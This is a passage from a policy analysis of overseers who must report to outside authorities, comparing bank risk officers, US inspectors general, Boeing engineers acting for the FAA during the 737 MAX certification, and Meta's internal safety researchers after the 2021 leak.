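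An external duty is more relevant at HBOS than at Lehman. Senior compliance staff needed the FSA's approval, and once approved, they had to tell it anything it would reasonably expect to know. Executives at HBOS would have known that Moore dealt with the regulator. But by Moore's account the quarrel was about slowing down sales, and he does not say that colleagues hid things from him because he might pass them on. The FSA's interest may even have strengthened his position for a time, since it had warned HBOS that controls in the retail bank were not keeping up with its drive for sales.

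### Do stronger risk officers make banks safer?

Lehman and HBOS attracted attention because they failed, and a bank that ignored its risk officer but survived would not have had an official inquiry. Statistical studies avoid this selection bias by including surviving banks.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied about 70 of the largest American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010. They scored the strength of each company's risk management. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was high compared with the chief executive's. The score also depended on how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience.

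The main outcome was tail risk, meaning exposure to rare but very large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli measured it as the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with higher scores before the crisis had lower tail risk during it, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

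The score measures an officer's status, which is not quite the same as access to decisions. A highly paid officer may be harder to ignore, but published accounts do not show whether anyone consulted that officer before signing a deal. Lehman, for example, had a chief risk officer and a large staff, but its board's finance and risk committee generally met only twice a year.

In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied whom banks' risk officers reported to. Their full sample had 372 American banks, but they had details about risk officers for far fewer. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Banks with more independent directors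 did not show the same advantage, and some of the usual measures of good governance were associated with worse results. Whether the board hears directly from the risk officer may matter more than how independent its directors formally are.

The third study, *The Hazards of Expert Control* by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017), points the other way. It followed more than 150 large American banks from the mid-1990s until after the crisis. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer later held more of the newer and riskier derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a company defaults on its debts. The sociologists suggest that many of the new officers saw their job as getting the best return for a given amount of risk, so they helped their banks take as much risk as the rules allowed. Traders and their managers may also have policed themselves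 less once somebody else was responsible for risk.

If the first reason is right, these officers probably had good access to decisions, because they were helping colleagues do what those colleagues already wanted to do. The officers would then resemble the friendly board in Adams and Ferreira's model, except that shareholders may not have benefited from the friendliness.

All three studies face the problem that banks choose their own risk officers, which can make comparisons between banks misleading. Suppose, for example, that cautious banks lose 5% in a crisis and bold ones lose 20%, and that the risk officer makes no difference to either loss.

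| | Banks with a strong risk officer | Banks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious banks (lose 5%) | 40 | 10 |
| Bold banks (lose 20%) | 10 | 40 |
| Average loss | 8% | 17% |

Banks with strong officers appear to lose about half as much, even though the officers achieved nothing. The same problem can also hide a real benefit, because a bank that plans to expand into derivatives has good reason to hire a risk officer first, and a regulator may press a badly run bank to appoint one. Either could help explain what Pernell and her colleagues found.

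Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by comparing each company with itself over time. This removes the effect of fixed differences between companies, but not of changes in a company's attitude to risk. For example, a new chief executive who wants less risk may promote the risk officer and sell the dangerous assets in the same year. The evidence still favours giving risk officers rank and a direct line to the board, because two studies using different measures found that banks with these arrangements did better in the crisis. The evidence on the size of the benefit is much weaker, and none of the studies compares officers who must report to a regulator with officers who don't have to.

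### How risk managers become influential

For *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (2015), Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo followed the risk managers of two large British banks over several years.

The researchers looked closely at the tools that risk managers made, such as reports, models and scenarios. In one bank, risk managers kept adapting their tools to the people who used them, incorporating what business managers knew and discussing the results with those managers in person. Senior executives came to use this work in important decisions. In the other bank, risk managers had influence over a narrower, more technical area, and making a good model did not guarantee that people outside their specialty would listen to them.

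This suggests that risk officers can earn some of their access by being useful. But two banks are too few to separate the effect of the tools from differences in personality or in how much the chief executive cared about risk. Working so closely with the business also has a drawback, because a risk manager who needs a trader's help to build a scenario may be reluctant to choose one that makes the trader look reckless.

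Something similar happened at Lehman. Roger Nagioff, who replaced Gelband, thought the firm had made far too many takeover loans. In May 2007, he showed Fuld a calculation, made for their meeting, showing that the firm could lose $3.2 billion on them. According to Valukas, Fuld was surprised and concerned, and let Nagioff take a plan for limiting the loans to the executive committee. Antoncic had been making much the same argument. Nagioff had a clear number, but he also ran the business that would have to shrink, so nobody could accuse him of not understanding it. Even then, Lehman did not cut back sharply until August.

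### A personal duty to tell the regulator

After the crisis, the UK made it easier to hold individual bankers responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, regulators must approve the people in the most senior jobs, including the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators can fine or ban managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the areas they run.

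Senior managers must also disclose any information that the regulators would reasonably expect to know. These are now the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which replaced the FSA. The duty is personal and applies even if the chief executive would prefer silence. Its wording closely follows the older rule for people the FSA had approved, but managers are under more pressure to take it seriously. A manager who learns of something outside their own responsibilities can normally assume that the colleague in charge of that area is dealing with it.

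This is close to the arrangement that critics fear, since everybody at the bank knows that the risk officer may have to tell the regulator. But the duty also binds the chief executive, the finance chief and the heads of the main businesses. A business head who hides a problem from the risk officer still has to disclose it to the regulator, and may have to explain later why the risk officer did not know. Executives also need to show that they took reasonable steps, which gives them another reason to consult the risk officer and record the advice, though some of this consultation will be only for appearances.

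In a prominent case under the disclosure rule, the FCA decided in 2023 to fine and ban Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, for approving a letter that misled the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but reduced the fine. The case shows that the rule applies to a bank's chief executive, but Staley was not an overseer, so it doesn't show how risk officers use the rule.

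Official evaluations of the regime have been favourable, but they did not measure whether colleagues told risk and compliance officers more or less than before. The FCA's 2019 review of banks found that senior managers had become clearer about what they were accountable for, but that many firms struggled to explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that the regime was having a positive effect on behaviour, though firms may be reluctant to tell their own regulator that its rules do not work. The regime also started for all banks on the same day, so there was no similar group of banks for comparison.

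Banks complained more about paperwork and slow approvals than about the duty to disclose. In July 2025, the government and the two regulators proposed changes meant to eventually halve the regime's burden, but they left the disclosure duty in place. The Treasury proposed to require advance approval for fewer jobs, and to move the rules on certifying less senior staff out of legislation so that the regulators could simplify them. The regulators planned to settle the first changes in mid-2026, with larger ones to follow once Parliament had changed the law.

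One of the smaller changes could affect risk officers. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a bank can appoint a stand-in for 12 weeks without approval. Under the existing rule, the regulators had to approve a permanent successor within that time. They proposed that the bank need only apply within the 12 weeks, and that the stand-in could stay until the regulators decided. This is sensible when the delay is the regulator's fault, but a stand-in who wants the permanent job may be slow to challenge the executives who are choosing the successor. Leaving the post empty is probably worse. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had spent about eight months of the previous year without a chief risk officer.

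## Inspectors general in the US government

Inspectors general in the US government have a reporting duty that comes with deadlines and that most of their colleagues do not share. Senior risk officers at British banks must also tell their regulators about serious problems, but so must the executives around them.

Inspectors general audit, inspect and investigate the agencies they work in. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, the inspector general's staff audited waiting times at a group of hospitals, and separately investigated allegations that employees at one hospital had manipulated the figures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), 70 of these offices were operating in July 2026. With the Senate's approval, the president appoints half of the inspectors general, including those at the big departments.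 The heads of the agencies they oversee appoint the other half.

### What the 1978 Act requires

Johnson, Newcomer and Allison (2015), in *Balancing Independence and Positive Engagement*, describe an early inspector general post that had no legal protection. The agriculture secretary created it in the 1960s after the department's auditors failed to notice fraudulent payments, and a later secretary, Earl Butz, abolished it. Paul Light, in *Monitoring Government* (1993), concluded that the episode showed the need for "some measure of independence". Congress created an inspector general for the health and education department by law in 1976, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 added 12 more.

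The Act requires inspectors general to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems. As amended, it provides for this in several ways:

- Twice a year, the inspector general gives the agency head a report that includes recommendations the agency has not carried out. The head may add comments, but must send the report to Congress unaltered within 30 days and publish it within 60.
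- If a problem is "particularly serious or flagrant", the inspector general tells the head immediately. The head then has seven days to send the report to Congress, again unaltered. This is called a seven-day letter.
- The inspector general's office posts its recommendations online within three days of giving the agency head the final version.

The agency head therefore gets the bad news first but cannot edit or stop it.

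Inspectors general have a right to see their agency's records, and they can issue subpoenas and question people under oath. They hire their own staff. They must protect the identity of employees who complain to them, but unlike ombudsmen, they can formally investigate the complaints. An agency head cannot block an audit or investigation, except in some cases for national security reasons.

The Act also bars agency heads from giving the inspector general a programme to run. An inspector general who helped choose a contractor would later have to audit that choice. But this separation leaves the inspector general with little influence while the agency is making its decision. The Act requires inspectors general to review proposed laws and regulations, so they can give some advice in advance, but it gives them no right to attend the meetings where officials make everyday decisions about contracts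 and spending.

### The dispute over records

The Justice Department's inspector general also oversees the FBI, which for years handed over the records the office asked for. In 2010, the FBI began withholding some records because laws restricted the use of certain material, such as grand jury evidence, wiretaps and credit reports. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley (2014) dates the first problems to 2009.

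In August 2014, 47 inspectors general sent Congress a joint letter complaining about the Justice Department, the Peace Corps and the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents. Federal News Network reported that the board had claimed attorney-client privilege to withhold some of its records from an official whom Congress had given a right to them.

The Justice Department eventually released the records for three disputed reviews. According to the Washington Examiner's *US inspectors general say gov’t has blocked access*, the inspectors general complained that it did so only after finding that the reviews would help its leaders. The department's spokesman said it first had to find legal exceptions that allowed the release. Even if he was right about the law, the department's leaders had gained some control over which reviews could go ahead. An inspector general in this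 position is like a director in Adams and Ferreira's model, who hears from the chief executive only when the chief executive expects to benefit.

In July 2015, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, largely supported the FBI. It concluded that the right to "all records" did not override specific restrictions on wiretap, grand jury and credit report information, though inspectors general could still see it for many of their reviews. CIGIE (2015), the inspectors general's council, warned Congress that other agencies might now withhold crucial records too, and said the Commerce Department had already refused some.

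Congress responded with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, which lets inspectors general see agency records despite restrictions in other laws, unless Congress has expressly limited their access. The Act also made it easier for them to compare data across agencies' computer systems, which can reveal fraud without anyone's help.

The FBI had shared these records for years while the inspector general was already reporting to Congress, so the reporting duty cannot by itself explain why the FBI stopped. Fear of publicity may have made its lawyers more cautious, but the FBI's stated reason was the secrecy laws. The inspectors general's link to Congress also helped them regain access. If managers refuse to give an internal auditor records, the auditor can appeal to the board but cannot get the law changed. Still, regaining access took about six years, and a review that arrives years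 late may be of little use.

The dispute is much weaker evidence about access to decisions than about access to records. The inspectors general knew which records they wanted and could complain when an agency refused. They would have had more trouble complaining about a meeting they had never heard of, or a decision that nobody wrote down. The 2016 Act strengthened their right to records but did not give them a right to attend meetings.

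As an extra safeguard, the inspectors general of the CIA and the wider intelligence community must certify in their six-monthly reports to Congress whether they have had "full and direct access to all information" relevant to their work. An agency that withholds records therefore risks a complaint to Congress.

### Answering to the agency and to Congress

In the summer of 2014, Johnson and colleagues interviewed six inspectors general, 21 of their staff, seven agency leaders and two congressional staff members. They had approached ten inspectors general, and those with the worst relationships may have been less willing to take part.

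Four of the six inspectors general did not attend their agency's leadership meetings and said they wanted to avoid policy decisions. The other two attended to listen or give updates on their work, but stayed out of policy discussions. Five of the six met the agency head or deputy regularly, usually every two weeks or every month, to discuss matters such as unfinished recommendations and trouble getting information. One described these meetings as mostly one-way, with the agency head saying very little.

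By the standard of the first section, this is poor access to decisions. The duty to report to Congress explains at most part of it, since the inspectors general partly chose limited access to protect their independence. An auditor with no external duty could have the same reason to stay away.

Comparing the six agencies is more informative because their inspectors general all had much the same duty to Congress. Relations were good in four agencies and strained in two. In one of the four, staff brought problems to the inspector general's office because they expected fair treatment, and a leader in another called the inspector general a useful and trustworthy tool. A leader in one of the two strained agencies said that "IG is a dirty word everywhere in the agency." In the other, the agency's top lawyer regularly challenged the inspector general's authority, and the two sides disagreed about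 access to information.

Some of the strain came from the link to Congress. A leader in one of the strained agencies was concerned that Congress was making requests to the inspector general that the agency could not see. In one strained agency, leaders also wanted the inspector general to confirm to outsiders, including Congress, that the agency was performing well. Yet four other agencies had the same duty to report to Congress without these problems, so how people handle the duty seems to matter a good deal, though six agencies are too few to show how much.

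A memoir by Clark Kent Ervin, who was acting inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security, connects reporting to Congress with a loss of access, which is closer to what critics fear. Ervin wrote that after a difficult congressional hearing about one of the office's reports, Secretary Tom Ridge asked, "Are you my Inspector General?" and complained that the inspector general he had worked with as governor of Pennsylvania had not constantly embarrassed him. Ervin also wrote that Ridge was reluctant to meet the office's staff, which made their inquiries harder. The memoir gives one side's account of a quarrel.

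The link to Congress can also give an inspector general more influence inside the agency. During a standoff, one of the six drafted a seven-day letter and spoke informally to contacts in Congress, and the agency gave way under congressional pressure. In another case, a member of Congress held up legislation for an agency until it became more responsive to its inspector general. None of the six had ever sent a seven-day letter. Perhaps the threat was usually enough, though some may also have hesitated because sending one would damage relations for years.

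The inspectors general usually tried to keep agency leaders from being surprised. They showed reports to the agency before showing them to Congress, and often warned its leaders of critical ones in advance. There was no sign in the interviews that they negotiated the content of critical reports. An earlier survey suggests a reason for the advance notice. Newcomer and Grob (2004) asked inspectors general's offices what helped to get recommendations carried out, and the most common answer, given by 48.9%, was good communication with the department and its managers.

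Congress also discourages inspectors general from becoming too friendly with their agencies. Committee staff watch for those who seem too close, and may call a hearing if they find one. One staff member admitted that it was hard to tell an inspector general who had been captured by the agency from an incompetent one. The auditors in Quebec who kept secrets for their top managers had no legislature watching them this closely. In *U.S. Inspectors General*, a book based on case studies and a survey, Johnson and Newcomer (2019) likewise emphasise that inspectors general have to deal with many people inside and outside government.

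### The dismissals of January 2025

A cabinet secretary cannot dismiss an inspector general whom the president appointed. Before removing one, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since a 2022 amendment, a substantive reason.

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 or 18 inspectors general (counts differ) without giving that notice. Each received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, the dismissals covered all but two of the inspectors general at cabinet agencies. Trump told reporters that he did not know them, but that some people thought some were unfair or not doing their jobs. Because he dismissed so many at once, the dismissals are hard to attribute to anything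 a particular inspector general had told Congress.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found that the president had broken the law, adding, "That much is obvious," as Mike Spector of Reuters reported. But she did not reinstate them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she reasoned that the president could then give Congress the required notice and remove them again 30 days later, and that losing those 30 days was not the kind of irreparable harm that would justify a court order. She postponed the rest of the case, including a claim for back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member.

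By July 2026, the Supreme Court had endorsed presidents' broad power to remove independent agency officials, according to Law360's *Ex-EEOC Vice Chair Drops Suit Contesting Her Firing*. The Congressional Research Service says the effect on inspectors general is unclear. Congress could try to limit their removal to cases of misconduct or neglect, as it has for the inspector general of the Postal Service, but such a limit may now be harder to defend in court.

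The legal protection therefore did little against a president willing to ignore the notice rule. It may still help against an agency head, whom a critical report is more likely to embarrass. Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) go further and call the dismissals an "existential threat" to federal watchdogs.

Most of the offices have survived, but many are weaker. Vacancies stayed high through 2025 and 2026, and acting inspectors general who want the permanent job may hold back, much like stand-in risk officers at banks. Some inspectors general and staff disagreed in an earlier survey by the government's audit office, noting that acting inspectors general have the same legal powers and usually come from the office's career staff. Staff cuts have also affected at least some offices. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, found that some offices issued far fewer reports than usual in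 the first half of the 2026 fiscal year. Staff cuts could explain that drop even if agencies were as willing as before to share information.

In late 2025, the White House budget office also withheld money from the inspectors general's council for more than a month. Several websites that the council hosts went offline, including pages where the public could report fraud. An inspector general's office that loses outside tips has to rely more on information from the agency it oversees.

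Some inspectors general may be gaining more access to agency decisions. After widespread fraud in pandemic relief programmes, the Biden administration brought them into meetings about preventing fraud in new programmes, and a March 2026 order by President Trump put some on an anti-fraud task force. Agencies evidently want their advice when it could save money, even though inspectors general must report to Congress. But helping to design fraud checks creates the conflict that the ban on inspectors general running programmes was meant to avoid. Some of their offices now have political appointees in management jobs, a marked break with past practice. Agency leaders may be more open with an office run by people they trust politically, but Congress would have less reason to trust what that office tells it.

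## Boeing engineers who act for the aviation regulator

The Boeing engineers who approve aircraft designs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, have much less protection than inspectors general. They act for the FAA when they sign an approval, but Boeing pays and supervises them.

Their position attracted attention after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traced who had known about the software's problems. It drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

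### How delegation works

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees:

1. Boeing gives the FAA plans that explain how it will show that each part of the aircraft meets the safety rules.
2. The FAA decides which approvals to keep and which to delegate. It is supposed to keep those for new or safety-critical designs.
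3. Boeing tests and analyses the design. If the FAA has delegated the approval, a Boeing engineer called an authorised representative decides on its behalf whether the design complies.
4. The FAA reviews some of this work and certifies the aircraft if it is satisfied.

Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

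Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who regularly dealt with a contact at the agency. In 2009, Boeing received a new kind of authorisation that let it appoint and manage the engineers itself. This put Boeing managers and advisers between the engineers and the FAA's specialists. An international team of regulators that reviewed the MAX's certification in 2019 found that the engineers could contact the FAA only with technical questions about its accepted methods for showing compliance.

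The change was partly meant to reduce the inquiries FAA specialists had to answer, but it also removed many of the ordinary conversations in which an engineer might have mentioned a worry.

One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would. In practice, the FAA rarely removed anyone, and one case took more than three years. Even so, engineers appointed by the FAA have some reason to protect their reputation with the agency, while those appointed by Boeing have more reason to please the company.

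### What the engineers knew about MCAS

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines and their position on the wing made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail that tilts the aircraft up or down. At first, it worked only at high speeds in unusual conditions and could move the stabiliser at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

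Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid drawing attention to the software. If the FAA had required simulator training for pilots switching from the previous 737, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the cost could have reached nearly $400 million.

The records show what the representatives and the FAA knew:

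| Information | Boeing's representatives | The FAA |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly (2012) | At least four knew | No evidence that anyone told it |
| Staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system (2013) | One agreed to the plan | No evidence that the representative told it |
| MCAS might depend on a single sensor, and could activate repeatedly (2015–2016) | One raised both concerns inside Boeing | The representative did not pass them on |
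| Boeing had made MCAS more powerful (2016) | At least one studied its behaviour on a low-speed test flight | Its test pilots knew, but two other important offices did not |
| A warning that the plane's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet (2017) | One knew, and agreed to delay the repair until 2020 | Boeing did not acknowledge the fault until after the first crash |

The simulator result mattered because FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. The test pilot found the slow response "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It told the committee that it had found no record of sharing them with the FAA, and that it was not required to do so.

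The 2013 plan was more deliberate. The staff behind it feared that calling MCAS new would have "a greater certification and training impact", so they planned to keep the name inside Boeing but describe the software to outsiders as part of the existing speed trim system, which also adjusted the stabiliser. Boeing later wrote to the committee that the team had simply decided to keep the name, and did not mention what they had planned to tell outsiders.

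On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official to let the company remove the system from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the change, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

### Did colleagues hide things from the engineers?

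There is little sign in the records that Boeing staff kept the problems with MCAS from anyone who might tell the FAA, although critics of external reporting would expect them to have done so. The staff who wanted to play down MCAS took their plan to a representative for approval. Several representatives knew about the simulator result, and colleagues openly discussed the sensor with the representative who was worried about it.

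Some people with more power than the representatives also lacked this information. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the expansion of MCAS. He told the committee that he had not known at the time that the system relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had responded so slowly. Colleagues had no obvious reason to fear that Teal would pass information to the FAA, so a reporting duty is a poor explanation for what he did not know.

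Emails show what people told the representatives, but seldom what they decided not to mention. Colleagues, like the manager in the first section who confides in a lenient overseer, may have been open because they did not expect the representatives to pass much on. If so, the representatives' good access does not show that they would have kept it if they had called the FAA more often.

Their duty to the FAA was also limited. Representatives had to decide whether designs complied with the rules, but had no specific duty to report other concerns. An engineer could therefore think a design was risky, approve it as compliant and not tell the FAA, without necessarily breaking a rule.

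### Why the engineers stayed silent

Boeing's control over the engineers is a more convincing explanation. In November 2016, an internal Boeing survey found that 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. Teal and the MAX's general manager knew about the survey but told investigators that undue pressure was not a significant problem.

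These figures are high for people who are supposed to make safety decisions independently. But the survey does not show how many representatives changed a decision because of the pressure, and without a matching survey from before 2009, we cannot tell whether Boeing's control made things worse.

The best-documented engineer raised concerns inside Boeing without softening them, unlike the internal auditors who lowered their risk ratings. In December 2015, the engineer asked in an email, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA is angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air). After a test flight in June 2016, the same engineer noticed that MCAS was repeatedly working against the pilot and recommended that Boeing investigate.

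In response to the concerns, a fellow engineer wrote that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data were faulty, but it did not shut down in either crash. Participants in a meeting on 22 June concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and no need to redesign the software to deal with a faulty sensor. Boeing made a small adjustment, and the representative did not take the concerns to the FAA.

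Fear may have played a part, but the engineer may also have believed the answers. Test pilots were among those who dismissed the concerns, and they presumably knew more than most engineers about how a pilot would react. The emails also stand out more in hindsight. Boeing's engineers must have asked many other questions about the MAX that turned out not to matter, and an engineer could not have sent every one of them to the FAA.

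An easy way to contact the FAA would have helped in either case. A representative who was only half convinced could have asked an FAA specialist for a second opinion without accusing anyone. Under Boeing's arrangement, asking would probably have looked like going over a manager's head.

The silence about the faulty warning is harder to excuse. The FAA did not consider the warning necessary for safety, but it was part of the design the agency had approved, so it had to work on every MAX. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working warning. The representative who agreed to the delay therefore had a clearer reason to tell the FAA than the engineer who was worried about the sensor did.

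### A regulator that missed what it was told

The FAA also failed to use some of the information it had. Boeing says it repeatedly told the agency that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and FAA test pilots did know about the change. But the pilots did not tell the office that oversaw Boeing's representatives or the office that decided on pilot training, and both learned of it only after the first crash. Boeing made this lapse in communication more likely by failing to update its certification plans.

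The FAA also gave up chances to examine MCAS more closely. It had originally kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered the system. In December 2016, it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. The next month, it rejected the other, which needed corrections, but let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists, as they did over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. Only about a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond. Still, a Boeing engineer who knew the FAA had this reputation might reasonably have doubted that calling it was worth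 the risk.

The FAA apparently never received the simulator result or the representative's concerns about the sensor, so its failure to listen cannot explain everything. Boeing's control and the narrow duty better explain these omissions, while the FAA's own failings better explain why it did not know about the expanded software. The House committee did not investigate other manufacturers, so it could not compare Boeing with a company where representatives spoke to the FAA more freely.

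After the first crash, the FAA's Boeing office reviewed how Boeing had handled MCAS. The office's draft report found gaps in what Boeing had told the FAA but no violations of the rules. If that was right, punishing people for breaking the existing rules would not have been enough to prevent those gaps.

### The 2020 reform and its results

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It addresses several of these problems:

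- Neither the manufacturer nor the FAA may forbid a representative to contact FAA staff.
- The FAA must approve new representatives, though the company still selects them.
- Supervisors at makers of large airliners may not interfere with a representative's work, and violations can lead to fines.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that change the flight path without a command from the pilots.

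The last of these would have covered MCAS. It also puts the duty on the company, so an engineer who wants the FAA to know about such a system can tell a manager that the law requires disclosure. That is easier than announcing a personal decision to inform on the company.

The Act also set up a panel of experts to review Boeing's safety culture and its use of delegation. The panel held more than 250 interviews and examined seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (FAA, February 2024), found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, which left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation.

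Managers still had some opportunities to retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom Boeing furloughs first. A manager can use either without making a threat or leaving much evidence. An engineer may also be careful simply because a manager has that power. Some staff the panel interviewed, including representatives, doubted that Boeing's systems for reporting safety problems would protect them from retaliation.

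The panel made 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. In a September 2024 statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, the FAA agreed with all of them and said it was tracking the work on each.

The FAA has since shown cautious confidence in Boeing. In 2025, it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. That September, it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some individual MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. These decisions concern the overall quality of Boeing's work and do not show whether its representatives now speak more freely.

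Earlier the same month, the FAA had proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off on a MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The old pressure had therefore not disappeared three years after the reform. If the representative told the FAA about it, the protection for direct contact worked in this case, but one case is not enough to tell how many other representatives kept quiet.

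## Safety researchers at Meta and OpenAI

Unlike Boeing's engineers, who could have called the FAA, researchers who study the harms of technology products usually have no regulator to report to. Outsiders therefore tend to learn of their findings when somebody leaks them or when the company invites an evaluator in. Meta tightened its control over internal research after a leak. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers a few weeks after outside evaluators published a report on a serious incident at the company. One of the three had worked closely with those evaluators.

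### Meta after the 2021 leak

Frances Haugen was a product manager at Facebook, as Meta was then called, on a team that dealt with political misinformation. Before leaving in 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, which went to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal. According to a widely quoted 2019 slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that this figure applied only to girls who already had such problems. It added that on 11 of the 12 issues studied, girls who were struggling were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

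Haugen had not worked on most of this research, but she could read it because Facebook's staff posted and debated studies on an internal network open to much of the company. This openness also helped people checking the company's products. A researcher studying eating disorders could find another team's experiment, and an engineer could come across a warning that nobody had thought to send them.

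In October 2021, Facebook made some of its internal discussion groups on safety and elections private. The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook also delayed some products to consider how critics might attack them and whether they could harm children. The publicity may therefore have given child safety more weight in product decisions for a while, though many employees could no longer see the research.

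Lawyers also became more involved. In September 2025, the Washington Post described documents that current and former Meta employees had given to Congress. About six weeks after Haugen's disclosures, Meta introduced new rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children, politics and harassment. Researchers could reduce the risk by bringing in a lawyer, so that legal privilege might cover the discussion, or by describing their findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal". Lawyers who direct investigations of cyberattacks use the first method for the same reason. The second is a form of softening, but the company advised it rather than researchers choosing it themselves.

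Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, then told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had shaped or suppressed studies of child safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a teenager interviewed in Germany had reported that strangers sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, in Meta's virtual world. Sattizahn said Meta had the evidence deleted.

Meta denied suppressing research and said that the researchers had used a few examples to construct a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues connected with its virtual reality division, including young people's safety. It also said that privacy law required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

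The privacy rules could explain why Meta deleted a recording, but not why it would want vaguer reports. The number of approved studies is also weak evidence, because Meta could approve 180 studies and still remove the most damaging question from each. There is also no count of the proposals that researchers withdrew or never made.

A separate court case partly supports the researchers. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use legal privilege to withhold certain communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or change findings about harm to teenagers. Meta called these discussions routine and said that nobody had deleted any findings.

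An existing law may also have discouraged Meta from counting the young children who used its headsets. The main US law on children's online privacy applies to a general-audience service once the company actually knows that it is collecting data from a child under 13, so a count could have created expensive obligations. In Arlen and Kraakman's model, a company in this position investigates less, whether or not it trusts its researchers.

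### A leak compared with a duty

Meta's response is good evidence that a company may restrict information after an embarrassing disclosure, and that the restrictions can affect people who had nothing to do with it. It is weaker evidence about external reporting duties, because Haugen took whole documents without warning and chose who received them. Under a duty, everybody can know in advance what the overseer must report, and the company can prepare its explanation. Managers may find that easier to accept than the possibility that any of several thousand employees is copying documents.

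A reporting duty could also frighten managers more than a leak would, because few employees will ever do what Haugen did, but a researcher with a duty is supposed to report every time the conditions apply.

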